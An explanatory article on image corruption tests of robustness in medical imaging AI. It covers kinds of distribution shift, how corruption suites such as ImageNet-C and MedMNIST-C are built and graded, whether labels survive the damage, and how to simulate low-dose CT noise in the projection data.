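# Image corruption tests of robustness in medical imaging AI

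## What is an image corruption test?

An image corruption test measures how much a model's performance drops when a tester damages its input images in a controlled way. In medical imaging, the model is usually a neural network, a program that learned from labelled scans to detect a disease or outline an organ. The damage imitates the effects of problems in ordinary practice, such as a patient moving or an X-ray exposure that is too weak.

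For example, a network may correctly give a high "lesion" score to a chest radiograph from a patient who has a lung lesion. The tester then blurs the image slightly and runs the network again. The correct label is the same because the patient has not changed, but the score may now fall below the threshold at which the software reports a finding. One image proves little, so the tester repeats the comparison over a whole labelled test set, with several kinds of damage at several strengths, and records how performance falls.

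Blur, for example, removes fine detail that radiologists need (*MedProbCLIP*, 2026). It can also do more harm than the image's appearance suggests. *Effects of Image Degradation on Deep Neural Network Classification* describes tests on a network that detects fractures of the scaphoid, a small wrist bone. When the damaged images were about equally close to their originals, pixel for pixel, the network lost 5% to 12% more accuracy from blur than from other kinds of damage that didn't change the image's geometry.

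Blur affects the detection of some findings more than others. *Frozen Foundation-Model Embeddings Discard Small-Lesion Signal in Chest Radiography* (2026) describes an experiment on three findings: an enlarged heart, fluid in the lungs and a lung lesion. The researchers trained classifiers on clean radiographs, then ran each one on clean test images and on the same images with one small patch blurred or otherwise altered. They expected almost no change in the results for the heart and the fluid, because the evidence for those is spread across the whole image.

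### Distribution shift and its kinds

Researchers damage images to test a model because the data it meets in use is rarely the same kind as the data it was trained on. This difference is called distribution shift. In *Causality matters in medical imaging*, Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019) sorted it into five kinds. Each kind changes a different link between the image X, the label Y that the model should predict, and the patient's real anatomy Z. Nobody observes Z directly, and the image records it imperfectly.

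| Kind of shift | What differs between training and use | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Acquisition | How the image records the anatomy, P(X given Z) | Training scans come from a 3-tesla MRI scanner; the clinic has a 1.5-tesla one |
| Population | The anatomy of the people, P(Z) | Training patients are over 60; the clinic's patients are under 40 |
| Prevalence | How common the disease is, P(Y) | Half the training images show pneumonia; one in fifty does in the clinic |
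| Manifestation (disease appearance) | How the disease shows in the body, P(Z given Y) | Training tumours are large and late; a screening programme finds small, early ones |
| Annotation | How people label the same image, P(Y given X) | Senior radiologists labelled the training set; trainees at another centre use a different grading scale |

The age example is a split that Kahl, Erkan and colleagues (2024) used in *SURE-VQA* to test models that answer questions about medical images. The prevalence example is invented, but balanced training sets like the one in it are fairly common. For instance, Erenstein, Krijnen and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Simulated Dose Reduction on the Performance of Artificial Intelligence*, built each of their chest X-ray sets so that half the images showed the disease.

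A move from one hospital to another usually combines several kinds of change in the data. In *Robust and Efficient Medical Imaging with Self-Supervision* (2022), the skin images used for training came from clinics in the United States, while those used for the harder test came from Australia and New Zealand. The two collections differed in technology, demographics, disease prevalence and season.

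Separating these changes matters because they need different remedies. According to *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024), a light recalibration of a model's outputs can often correct for a change in disease prevalence, but only if nothing else has changed. Methods that adjust for a new scanner fail when prevalence has also changed. A new scanner and a change in prevalence can affect the model's scores similarly, so the scores alone may not be enough to tell which has happened.

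(Vocabulary varies here. Su, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating Distribution Shifts in Medical Image Analysis*, use "distribution shift" for the narrower case in which the images change but the relation between image and label holds. Much of the machine-learning literature calls that covariate shift.)

A corruption imitates acquisition shift but not the other kinds of shift. Blurring a radiograph changes only how the anatomy appears in the image, while the anatomy itself, the disease and the label stay the same. Blur or noise therefore cannot reproduce a change from adult to child patients, a change in how common a disease is, or the habits of a different annotator.

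Even for acquisition shift, image corruptions can imitate only some of the changes. *RadEdit* (2023) lists image resolution, contrast, patient positioning and image markings among the things that vary with scanner and protocol. A tester can easily edit resolution and contrast. Rotating the image, as the *MedProbCLIP* tests did, only crudely imitates repositioning the patient, who can turn in three dimensions. No filter can imitate the one acquisition shift that Kahl and colleagues tested, from CT and MRI slices in training to plain X-rays in use.

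Acquisition shift can also arise before a model leaves the laboratory. Castro and colleagues point out that when researchers exclude scans with noise, poor contrast or artefacts, they create much the same mismatch as a change of scanner would. A clean test set, meaning one without added corruption, is often selected for good image quality, so it may not represent the images a hospital produces.

### What counts as a corruption

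A corruption is a function. It takes an image x, a type k (blur, say) and a severity s, and returns a new image:

$$x' = c_{k,s}(x), \qquad y' = y$$

The second equation requires the correct label y to stay the same after the corruption. *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks* (2021) likewise says that a common corruption changes how an image looks but not what it means.

Each severity level is a numbered setting of some physical or numerical quantity. *MedMNIST-C* (Di Salvo, Doerrich and Ledig, 2024), which describes a set of corrupted medical test images, gives the example of a brightness setting that runs from 1.1 at severity 1 to 1.9 at severity 5. Jiu, Nijjer and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Impact of Radiographic Noise on Chest X-ray Semantic Segmentation*, used a longer scale. Their images had intensities from 0 to 1, and to simulate electronic noise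 they added to every pixel a random number with a standard deviation of 0.1 × s, where s is the severity and goes up to 10. At severity 10, the typical random error is as large as the whole range from black to white. They chose the extreme settings to find the point at which each model breaks.

Whether a corrupted image keeps its original label depends on where the label came from. Castro and colleagues suggest asking whether the label could have been different if someone had edited the image beforehand. A biopsy result would be the same, because blurring the image doesn't change what the pathologist found in the tissue. But a label that a radiologist assigned by looking at the image might change. If strong blur wipes out a small nodule, the patient still has the nodule, but a radiologist who saw only the blurred image would no longer report it. A model that misses the nodule has then failed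 to recover information that the image no longer contains. The designer of a test therefore has to check at each severity that the label is unchanged (y' = y), because the software that applies the blur cannot guarantee it.

### Average case and worst case

Researchers were testing neural networks on blurred and noisy images well before there was a standard way to do it. The standard became ImageNet-C, a corrupted version of ImageNet, the large collection of labelled photographs used in much of computer vision research. The preprint *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2018) introduced ImageNet-C, and *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) presented the final version, which has 15 types of corruption at five severities each. Most medical corruption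 suites are based on ImageNet-C.

The 2019 paper also has the definition that the field still uses. The ordinary accuracy of a classifier f is the probability that f(x) = y for a labelled image drawn from the test data D. Corruption robustness averages that probability over a set of corruptions C:

$$A_C = \mathbb{E}_{c \sim C}\; P_{(x,y)\sim D}\big(f(c(x)) = y\big)$$

An image corruption test applies randomly chosen corruptions to random test images and counts how often the classifier is still right. Each corruption is chosen as often as it occurs in practice.

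The phrase "as often as it occurs in practice" matters because expected accuracy depends on how common each severity is. Suppose a classifier is right on 92%, 90%, 84%, 73% and 56% of images at the five severities of blur. With equal weights, its expected accuracy is 79%. In a hospital where 60%, 25%, 10%, 4% and 1% of blurred images are at severities 1 to 5, its expected accuracy would be nearly 90%. Hendrycks and Dietterich intended the weights to approximate real frequencies, but a simple average over types and severities treats them all as equally common.

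Average-case testing differs from the better-known study of adversarial examples, which are images that someone has altered by a small amount chosen to make one particular model fail. Zhang, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification*, write the search as

$$\delta^* = \arg\max_{\|\delta\| \le \gamma} L(x+\delta,\, y;\, \theta)$$

Here L is the model's loss, which grows as its output moves away from the correct label, and θ denotes the model's learned parameters. The attacker searches every change δ up to a size limit γ for the one that increases the loss most. A corruption involves no such search. The tester chooses a blur without using any of the models and applies the same blur to all of them.

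The search can be very effective. *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (2026) describes attacks that used an image generator to alter radiographs. Classifier performance fell substantially, yet the clinician's diagnostic interpretation stayed the same in 95.9% of the cases evaluated. Such attacks expose a real weakness, but they give little indication of how often a model will fail in routine radiology, where nobody is searching for the changes that most harm its performance.

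This is roughly the case that Zhang and colleagues make for an average-case measure in medicine. They estimated how often a model's prediction stays correct under random corruption, using microscope images of colorectal tissue. Their smaller network, ResNet-18 (an old and widely used design), classified 90.68% of clean images correctly. Its score was 77.03% under changes of colour saturation and 40.20% under motion blur. A single mean over these conditions would hide how low the score fell under motion blur. Average-case and worst-case robustness are also partly related. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that a defence against adversarial examples made a network considerably more stable under common small changes, even though attackers had already found a way around that defence.

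### Why testers use corruptions

Image corruption tests are attractive mainly because they need no new expert labels, which are scarce and expensive in medicine. A corrupted image keeps the label of its original. Images from a working hospital come without labels, which, as Castro and colleagues observe, makes performance after deployment difficult or impossible to assess.

Corruption tests also allow some comparisons that can't be made any other way. Ideally, a study of how a lower X-ray dose affects a model would expose the same patient several times at different doses, but Erenstein and colleagues rule this out as unethical because radiation can cause cancer. They instead simulated dose reductions of 50% and 75% on existing radiographs.

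Simulation also lets testers control how strong a corruption is. Jiu and colleagues set their scale for quantum noise, the graininess that comes from too few X-ray photons, so that doubling the severity halves the signal-to-noise ratio. Testers can then find the severity at which a model starts to fail, which they cannot do by comparing two hospitals.

In an image corruption test, the cause of a failure is also known. The model, patients and labels are the same for the original and corrupted images, so if performance drops after blurring, the blur caused the drop. In contrast, the two chest X-ray collections in *Robust and Efficient Medical Imaging with Self-Supervision* came from different hospitals, with different equipment and patients. If a model does worse on the second collection, the cause might be any of these differences or something that nobody recorded.

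### Measures of performance

Accuracy, the share of images that a model classifies correctly, is misleading when a disease is rare, because a model that labels every image healthy will score well. Medical studies therefore report sensitivity, the share of diseased patients whom the model flags, and specificity, the share of healthy patients whom it does not flag. Both depend on the operating threshold, the score above which an output counts as positive. Lowering the threshold detects more disease but also causes more false alarms.

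The AUC, or AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), is calculated without choosing a threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen diseased image scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. Because it depends only on how the images rank, the AUC can miss harm caused by a corruption. If blur lowers every score by the same amount, the ranking and the AUC don't change, but sensitivity at a fixed threshold can drop sharply.

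Dice overlap is the usual measure for models that outline an organ or a tumour. It is twice the area that the model's outline shares with the expert's, divided by the sum of the two areas, and runs from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical outlines).

Calibration is how well a model's predicted probabilities match the observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about 80% of the images it assigns an 80% chance of disease actually show disease.

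A change in any of these measures is hard to interpret without knowing how strong the corruption was. Erenstein and colleagues found an average change in AUROC below 0.005 under simulated dose cuts. Jiu and colleagues report a fall of 0.355 under quantum noise on one task, telling a collapsed lung from a partly deflated one. They also report a fall of 0.843 in Dice overlap for lung outlines under severe electronic noise. Both teams added noise to chest X-rays, but Erenstein and colleagues stopped at a quarter of the normal dose, while Jiu and colleagues used a scale that ended at ten photons per pixel, far below any routine exposure.

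### Two meanings of "validation"

In machine learning, developers split their data into a training set, a validation set and a test set. They use the validation set during development to monitor learning and to stop the model from fitting the training images too closely. In medicine, however, validating a device means showing that it works.

The US Food and Drug Administration addressed this clash over the word "validation" in draft guidance on AI-enabled devices. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), the agency acknowledged that AI developers use the word for curating data or tuning a model during training. The agency itself uses it to mean confirming that a product can consistently meet the requirements of its intended use, according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. ImageNet-C adds to the confusion because its corrupted pictures come from ImageNet's "validation"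 images, which it uses as a test set.

A claim that a model "performed well in validation" can mean that it did well on the images its developers used to tune it. External validation, the stricter medical standard, tests the model on patients from a site or source that supplied no training data. A corruption test usually reuses images from the developers' own collection, so it does not count as external validation, however severe the corruption.

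## How is a corruption suite built?

A corruption suite is a fixed collection of damaged test images. To build one, the designer lists things that go wrong with images, chooses which faults to include, writes each one as an operation on pixel values, and picks a setting for every severity level. The designer then runs these operations over a labelled test set, checks that the labels are still correct, and stores the damaged images so that everybody tests on the same ones. Hendrycks and Dietterich set this pattern with ImageNet-C. Medical suites differ from it mainly in which faults they include and how their designers decided how severe to make them.

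### Choosing the faults

The 15 corruptions in ImageNet-C fall into four groups:

- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse noise
- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
- digital: contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression

Applying 15 types of corruption at five severity levels each produces 75 damaged copies of every photograph. Where possible, the damage also varies randomly within a level, so each image gets a different fog pattern, for example.

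Many of the faults on this list come from taking photographs outdoors. A medical suite has to drop some of them, such as frost on the lens, which doesn't occur in CT. It also has to add faults that ordinary cameras don't produce, such as the grainy interference pattern in ultrasound images.

MedMNIST-C covers 12 public datasets from nine modalities (types of imaging, such as ultrasound or CT). To build it, Di Salvo and colleagues reviewed the literature on each modality's artefacts and drew up a list of corruptions for each dataset. Every dataset gets JPEG compression and pixelation, but the other corruptions depend on how the images were made. Tissue and blood-cell slides get stain deposits and air bubbles. Skin images get black corners, which come from the dermatoscope (a magnifier for examining skin), and characters like those a camera prints over the picture. Chest X-rays and abdominal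 CT slices get gamma correction, a common luminance adjustment. Speckle is the only type of noise used for breast ultrasound and for optical coherence tomography (OCT), which uses light to image the layers of the retina.

Changes in opposite directions, such as brightening and darkening, also count as separate corruptions. The list for skin images includes both, while the list for retinal photographs includes only darkening. Counted this way, the lists range from six corruptions for OCT to 15 for skin images.

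Imam, Marew and Yaqub (2025), in *On the Robustness of Medical Vision-Language Models*, took the opposite approach. Their suite, MediMeta-C, uses the same seven corruptions for every modality: Gaussian noise, impulse noise, motion blur, zoom blur, brightness, contrast and pixelation. They applied these at five severities to blood-cell images, mammograms, chest X-rays, retinal photographs and OCT scans, which gives 7 × 5 × 5 = 175 corrupted sets. (Their description also mentions JPEG artefacts, but their results cover only the seven. *Assessing VLM Reliability for Medical Image Quality Evaluation Under Corruption and Bias* (2026), which uses MediMeta-C, lists the same seven.)

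Imam and colleagues criticise MedMNIST-C for its low-resolution images, for its modality-specific corruptions, and for ignoring that medical images contain less fine detail than photographs. The resolution complaint fits the original MedMNIST collection, whose images are 28 pixels wide, better than MedMNIST-C, whose images are 224 pixels wide. The main models that Imam and colleagues tested also take 224-pixel inputs, so they could not have used much extra detail.

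The disagreement about modality-specific corruptions is harder to settle. Using one list for all modalities lets researchers compare how well a model handles motion blur in X-rays and in OCT. But some corruptions on the list then have no obvious cause. Zoom blur, as Hendrycks and Dietterich describe it, occurs when a camera moves rapidly towards an object, which doesn't happen in a chest X-ray. And MediMeta-C has no speckle noise, although Di Salvo and colleagues treat speckle as the characteristic noise of OCT. A model could therefore score well on the OCT part of MediMeta-C without being tested on the noise most likely to occur in OCT images.

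Later suites mostly combine the two approaches. *RobustMedSAM* (2026) describes a test that applies Gaussian noise, blur, and changes in brightness and contrast to every dataset. It also applies faults specific to each modality, such as speckle for ultrasound, compression artefacts for endoscopy, and Rician noise for MRI. (MRI images show the magnitude of a two-component signal, so random errors in both components tend to brighten the dark parts of the image.) *MedFM-Robust* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2026) went furthest, with 12 general corruptions and 28 modality-specific ones, such as streaks from metal implants in CT and bubbles in endoscopy. In its tests of models that outline organs and lesions, nine of the 15 most damaging corruptions were modality-specific and would have been absent from a suite borrowed from photography.

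### Writing a fault as a formula

In the formulas below, x is the brightness of a pixel, from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The settings come from YAMLE, a software library that includes an adapted version of the ImageNet-C code, and apply to images more than 64 pixels wide. After most of these operations, the code clips the result, setting values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1.

| Corruption | New pixel value | Settings, levels 1 to 5 | Typical medical cause |
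|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | x + n, where n is random with standard deviation σ | σ = 0.08, 0.12, 0.18, 0.26, 0.38 | Electronic noise in the detector |
| Shot noise | Poisson(λx) / λ | λ = 60, 25, 12, 5, 3 | Too few X-ray photons, or too little light |
| Impulse noise | 0 or 1 for a random share p of values; x for the rest | p = 0.03, 0.06, 0.09, 0.17, 0.27 | Bit errors or faulty detector elements |
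| Speckle noise | x + xn, where n is random with standard deviation σ | σ = 0.15, 0.2, 0.35, 0.45, 0.6 | Scattered waves in ultrasound and OCT |
| Defocus blur | Average of x over a disc of radius r pixels | r = 3, 4, 6, 8, 10 | Microscope or retinal camera out of focus |
| Motion blur | Weighted average of x along a line, with spread w pixels | w = 3, 5, 8, 12, 15 | Patient or camera moves during exposure |
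| Brightness | x + b | b = 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 | Wrong exposure or lighting |
| Contrast | m + a(x − m), where m is the image's mean | a = 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1, 0.05 | Poor exposure, scattered radiation |
| Gamma | x to the power γ | Not in ImageNet-C | Software that adjusts luminance |
| JPEG compression | Compress at quality q, then decompress | q = 25, 18, 15, 10, 7 | Compression for storage or transfer |
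| Pixelation | Shrink to a fraction f of the width, then enlarge | f = 0.6, 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.25 | Enlarging a low-resolution image |

The types of noise differ in where they do their damage. Gaussian noise has the same strength everywhere. Shot noise imitates the counting of photons: λ is the average number of photons that a fully white pixel would receive, and the Poisson distribution describes how a count varies around its average. The random error then has a standard deviation of

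$$\sqrt{x/\lambda}$$

so it grows with brightness. In speckle noise the error is proportional to brightness itself, and a black pixel stays black. (The shot noise formula treats brightness as a photon count. That is only an approximation for a finished radiograph, because the scanner's software has already transformed the counts.)

Clipping can brighten the large black background that many medical images have. Gaussian noise makes about half the background pixels negative, and clipping sets these to 0 but leaves the positive errors, so the average brightness rises. At level 5 it rises by nearly 40 of the 256 grey levels in an 8-bit image. The noise test therefore also measures how a model handles a brighter background.

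The two kinds of blur replace each pixel with an average of its neighbours, taken over a disc for defocus blur and along a line for motion blur. YAMLE sets the line's angle at random between −45 and 45 degrees.

Brightness and contrast changes are simple arithmetic on each pixel. A gamma change leaves black and white unchanged and alters only the greys between them. With γ = 2, a mid-grey of 0.5 becomes 0.25.

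JPEG compression splits an image into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels, rewrites each block as a sum of wave patterns, from coarse to fine, and rounds the strength of each pattern. Lower quality means coarser rounding, which removes many of the fine patterns and can leave visible edges between blocks. Pixelation discards detail more directly by lowering the resolution, so at level 5 an image 224 pixels wide holds only as much information as one 56 pixels wide.

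Two suites can use the same name for different operations. "Brightness" in the table adds a constant of up to 0.5, while the brightness setting in MedMNIST-C, which goes up to 1.9, appears to be a multiplier. At the maximum settings, a dark pixel of 0.2 becomes 0.7 if the constant is added and 0.38 if the pixel is multiplied. Results for "brightness, severity 5" from two suites may therefore not be comparable.

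### A worked example

Take four neighbouring pixels with grey levels of 100, 120, 140 and 160, on the usual scale from 0 to 255. Their mean is 130. A contrast factor of 0.4 multiplies each pixel's distance from the mean by 0.4:

$$x' = 130 + 0.4\,(x - 130)$$

The first pixel starts 30 levels below the mean and ends up 12 below it, at 118. The four values become 118, 126, 134 and 142, so neighbours that were 20 levels apart are now 8 apart. So far, anyone who knows the factor can in principle reverse the change.

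Now add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 20 levels. Each pixel gets its own random error, so the difference between two neighbours has a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{20^2 + 20^2} \approx 28.3$$

The true difference of 8 levels is less than a third of that. The darker of any two neighbours now has a 39% chance of looking brighter. Without the loss of contrast, the true difference would have been 20 levels and the chance 24%.

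The order of the two operations also matters. If the noise is added first, the contrast reduction shrinks the noise along with the signal, from 20 levels to 8, and the chance of a reversal stays at 24%. Reducing contrast before adding noise is more harmful, and it corresponds to a scan in which the patient's tissue has low contrast and the detector then adds noise.

The size of the structure matters even more, because a reader or a network can average over many pixels, and the noise in an average falls with the square root of the number of pixels. For two neighbouring regions of 100 pixels each, the noise in each average is only 2 levels, and the chance of mistaking the darker region for the brighter one drops to about 0.2%. The same noise can therefore hide a tiny lesion but leave a large one visible.

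Both settings in this example are roughly level 1 in the table, the mildest in ImageNet-C. ImageNet-C applies them one at a time, apart from light JPEG compression when the images are saved. A real scan can easily have both faults at once.

### Who decides how severe "severe" is

Whoever builds a suite has to choose what each severity level stands for. Hendrycks and Dietterich deliberately chose a wide range, from "negligible to pulverizing", so that a test covers each fault thoroughly. But their settings suited photographs of everyday objects. The mildest contrast setting removes 60% of the contrast, which leaves a dog easy to recognize but may hide a faint shadow in a lung.

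Severity levels vary even within the ImageNet-C family. For images up to 32 pixels wide, YAMLE's Gaussian noise ranges from 0.04 to 0.10, so its strongest level is weaker than level 2 for larger images.

Di Salvo and colleagues set the levels separately for each dataset, which allows for differences between modalities but still relies on the designers' judgement. Zheng, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking PathCLIP for Pathology Image Analysis*, used four levels for their microscope slides. For brightness and contrast, these were 0.4, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.6. If a factor of 1 means no change, the settings run from much too low to much too high, with the two mild ones in the middle. The results table labels them −2, −1, 1 and 2, and reading these as a scale from mild to severe would lead to a misunderstanding of the results.

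Cui and colleagues set severity levels with a formula instead of by judgement. They measured how much each corrupted image resembled its original, using the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is 1 for identical images. Level 1 means an SSIM of 0.90 to 0.98, and level 5 means 0.50 to 0.59. For each corruption, a program searches for a setting that produces an SSIM in the required range. This makes different corruptions comparable, at least by this measure, but some never reach level 5. If those are left out of the level 5 average, it covers a different set of corruptions from the level 1 average.

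Similarity is also a poor guide to clinical harm. Shifting an image sideways by a few pixels can lower its similarity a lot but leave every lesion visible. Erasing a nodule 4 pixels wide would hardly affect the score, because the nodule takes up less than 0.03% of a 224 × 224 pixel image.

*MedQ-Deg* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2026), a test for models that answer questions about medical images, bases its severity levels on radiologists' judgments. Three board-certified radiologists viewed each of 18 corruptions over a continuous range of strengths. For each corruption, they marked the point up to which the diagnostic features were still intact and a second point at which diagnosis was difficult but still possible. These points became the two severity levels. This method is slower than using a formula and gives fewer levels, but each level has a clinical meaning that a hospital could use.

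A designer could strengthen each corruption until models start to fail. The resulting test separates good models from bad ones, but it can't show how fragile models are, because the designer chose the settings to make them fail.

A higher level should at least mean more damage to the image. *Reliability-Aware Probabilistic Fusion for Multimodal Learning with Incomplete Evidence* (2026) smoothed chest X-rays and added Gaussian noise at three levels, then confirmed that distortion increased from one level to the next. This check catches mistakes in the settings, but it doesn't show whether a doctor could still read the image.

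### Image size and bit depth

The effect of a blur with a radius of 3 pixels depends on how large the pixels are. Suppose a chest radiograph is 2,240 pixels wide and the model needs an image 224 pixels wide. Each pixel in the small image then covers a block of 10 × 10 pixels in the original. If the tester blurs the original, the radius shrinks to 0.3 of a pixel in the small image, and the blur will hardly affect the model. If the tester shrinks the image first, the same blur covers a radius of 30 original pixels.

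The effect on noise is just as large. If the resizing software averages each block of 100 pixels, the standard deviation of the noise falls from 20 levels to 2. If the software picks one pixel from each block, as some resizing methods do, it stays at 20. Two teams using the same images, formula and severity could therefore run very different tests.

Detector noise arises at full resolution, so adding it before resizing would be more realistic. ImageNet-C and MedMNIST-C both contain images 224 pixels wide, and MedMNIST-C starts from a collection already at that size. Corrupting small images takes little computation and makes the strength of the corruption predictable, but the noise grains are much coarser than those from a real detector.

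A corruption applied before resizing may also have no effect. Zheng and colleagues tested resolution by shrinking images by 20%, 40%, 60% or 80%. Some of their slide images were 1,024 pixels wide, and their model took 224-pixel inputs. If the shrinking came before the resizing, the first three settings would leave these images 819, 614 and 410 pixels wide, still more than the model can use. Only the 80% reduction, to 205 pixels, would make them smaller than the model's input.

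Resizing an image to the 224-pixel input degrades it before any corruption is added. In the example above, resizing removes 99% of the pixels from the "clean" image and shrinks a nodule from 40 pixels wide to 4.

Bit depth, which sets how many brightness levels a file can hold, causes similar trouble. The dataset catalogue of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, lists the ImageNet-C images as 8-bit, which allows 256 levels per colour. A CT scan typically has 12 bits, or 4,096 levels. Converting the whole range to 8 bits merges every 16 levels into one. Radiologists avoid most of this loss by choosing a window, a narrower range of values to spread over the display, but everything outside the window turns black or white.

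Rounding makes some corruptions permanent. The strongest contrast setting, 0.05, reduces a difference of 20 grey levels to one. Saving the image as an 8-bit file then rounds the values, so levels that were less than 20 apart often become identical. Before that rounding, a program that works with fractional values could still undo the change. Brightness changes also lose detail, through clipping. At level 5, everything that was brighter than mid-grey becomes pure white. Much of that detail would survive if the tester made the same change to the full 12-bit scan before choosing a window.

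A tester can avoid some of these problems by simulating the fault inside the scanner, before an image is formed. Pixel operations are far easier, though, and they are the only option for the many public datasets that contain only small 8-bit images.

### Checking that the label survives

Suppose a nodule 4 pixels wide, with an area of about 13 pixels, is 20 grey levels brighter than the lung around it. Defocus blur at level 1 averages over a disc of 29 pixels, so the difference at the centre of the nodule falls to 20 × 13/29, or about 9 grey levels. At level 5 the disc covers 317 pixels and the difference falls to 0.8 of a grey level. The nodule has then practically disappeared from an 8-bit file, but the image is still labelled "nodule".

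Blur that hides a small nodule in a chest X-ray would leave a large pool of fluid at full brightness except near its edges. The same blurred image can therefore have a correct label for the fluid and a false one for the nodule. The chest X-ray set in MedMNIST-C has 14 labels for every image, so no single severity limit can be right for all of them.

False labels distort the score in two ways. A model that reports no nodule is scored as wrong, so the measured loss of performance is too large. A model that still reports a nodule is scored as correct, although it must have used something other than the nodule, such as a marking that is common in images of sick patients. At high severities, a test with false labels may therefore give higher scores to models that rely on such shortcuts.

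Corruptions other than blur can also invalidate an image's label. An air bubble or a stain deposit can cover the only abnormal cells in a slide image. Changing the colours in a blood smear may make types of white cell harder to identify, because the colour of their granules helps to tell them apart. Cui and colleagues also include rotation, scaling and shifting among their general corruptions. If the model being tested outlines tumours, the tester has to transform the correct outline along with the image, or a perfect answer will count as wrong.

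Liu and colleagues made the most thorough label check among these suites. After the three radiologists had set the severity levels, each independently reviewed every pair of a damaged image and a question. They looked for pairs in which the damage had erased the features needed for the answer, and for questions that a model could answer from the text alone. The team discarded about 8.3% of the pairs for these two reasons combined, so the share with erased features must be lower, and kept 24,894. Reviewing individual pairs can catch images for which a severity level is too strong, even if that level is acceptable for the corruption on average.

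Their standard was also fairly lenient. A pair stayed in the set unless the damage had obliterated the features, but making the diagnosis from the damaged image without knowing the answer is harder than seeing that the features remain. A stricter check would ask radiologists who had never seen the originals to label the damaged images. If their label matches the original one, the label has survived the damage. Checking a sample of images at each severity would take much less work than reviewing them all, and would at least show the level at which the labels start to fail.

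### Freezing the suite

Most corruptions involve random numbers, so running the same code twice gives two different sets of images. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore published the corrupted images. In the notes to their code, they strongly recommend using these files instead of corrupting images during the test, so that every evaluation uses the same images. They saved the files as lightly compressed JPEGs, so an image with Gaussian noise also has slight compression damage.

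Stored files also protect against changes in software. YAMLE, for example, replaces the original motion blur with its own version to avoid depending on a particular graphics library. A test that uses this version differs slightly from the ImageNet-C test, even with the same name and severity. YAMLE's noise functions also return fractional grey levels, which an 8-bit file cannot hold.

The main drawback of storing corrupted images is their size. Di Salvo and colleagues published 183.6 GB of them, with a checksum for each file (a short code used to detect changes to its contents). To save space, they left out the kidney tissue dataset, one of 12. Researchers can recreate it with the published code, but its corruptions include impulse noise, so without the same random seed their copy will differ from the original in individual pixels. Zheng and colleagues stored no corrupted images and applied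 the corruptions during the test, which saved space but sacrificed exact repeatability.

A fixed suite also needs a rule about training. Hendrycks and Dietterich want to measure how a model handles corruptions it wasn't trained on, so they ask researchers not to train on the ImageNet-C corruptions, and to say so clearly if they do. Researchers may train with other distortions and with ordinary techniques such as cropping and mirroring. Hendrycks and Dietterich supply four extra corruptions for tuning a model during development: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and a change of colour saturation.

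Imam and colleagues reserve the corruptions in MediMeta-C for testing, whereas Di Salvo and colleagues publish theirs for both testing and training. To keep the two uses separate, in one version of their experiment they trained on some categories of corruption, such as noise and blur, and tested on a category they had left out. But the categories can overlap. MedMNIST-C classes pixelation as "digital" and defocus as "blur", yet both remove fine detail, so training on one gives a model some practice for the other.

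## How can a simulated corruption be made true to the scanner?

Most faults in a medical image arise before software builds the image from the scanner's measurements. For example, too few X-ray photons may reach the detector, or a patient may move while an MRI scanner is collecting data. The software can then spread one bad measurement across the whole image or turn fine noise into streaks. A tester who adds noise to the finished image skips these steps and may create an image that no scanner would produce.

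A more faithful simulation corrupts the scanner's measurements, then forms the image from them in the usual way. The method depends on how the scanner works.

### CT: noise in the projection data

A CT scanner sends X-rays through the body from many angles. Suppose N₀ photons set out along one ray and the attenuation along its path adds up to p. The average number that arrives is

$$n = N_0\, e^{-p}$$

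The scanner measures n and takes a logarithm to recover p. The values of p for all the rays make up the projection data, from which software reconstructs a cross-section of the body.

A photon count that averages n has a standard deviation of √n. After the logarithm, the variance of p is roughly

$$\mathrm{Var}(p) \approx \frac{1}{n} + \frac{N_e}{n^2}$$

The first term is quantum noise, and the second is electronic noise from the detector, with Nₑ expressing its strength as an equivalent number of photons. Halving the dose halves n. When quantum noise dominates, this doubles the variance and raises the standard deviation by a factor of √2, while cutting the dose to a quarter doubles the standard deviation.

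To imitate a low-dose scan, a tester calculates the variance that p would have at the lower dose, subtracts the variance p already has, and adds random errors to make up the difference. *Low-Dose CT Denoising via Sinogram Inner-Structure Transformer* (2022) describes such a simulation at 5%, 10% and 20% of the normal dose, with N₀ = 100,000 and Nₑ = 10. With those values, about 13,500 photons get through where p = 2 but only about 250 where p = 6, so the second ray is more than seven times as noisy. At 5% of the dose, only about 12 photons get through on the second ray, and electronic noise makes up nearly half of its variance.

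Reconstruction then gives the noise its texture. The classic method, filtered back-projection, sharpens the measurements and smears each one back along the path of its ray, so one wrong value leaves a faint line across the whole image. Where many noisy rays run in nearly the same direction, as they do from side to side through the shoulders, the lines add up to visible streaks. Nearby pixels share some of these errors, so CT noise is correlated and the square-root rule for averaging over pixels no longer holds exactly.

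The texture of the noise also depends on the reconstruction method. The simulator in *Assessing radiomics feature stability with simulated CT acquisitions* (2022) adds photon noise to the projections and can then reconstruct the image by filtered back-projection or by an iterative method, which adjusts the image repeatedly until it fits the measurements. The two methods can produce different-looking images from the same noisy measurements, so a tester needs to know which one the hospital uses.

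Some faults have no equivalent pixel operation. *Assessing Robustness to Noise* (2020) describes tests of head CT with three kinds of reduced scan: one with only every fourth projection, one with the first quarter of the angles, and one with a quarter of the tube current. The first two leave gaps in the data instead of adding noise. The researchers had to calculate the projections from finished scans, using simulation software from GE, a scanner manufacturer. They did not simulate electronic noise, and they left validation on real scans for future work.

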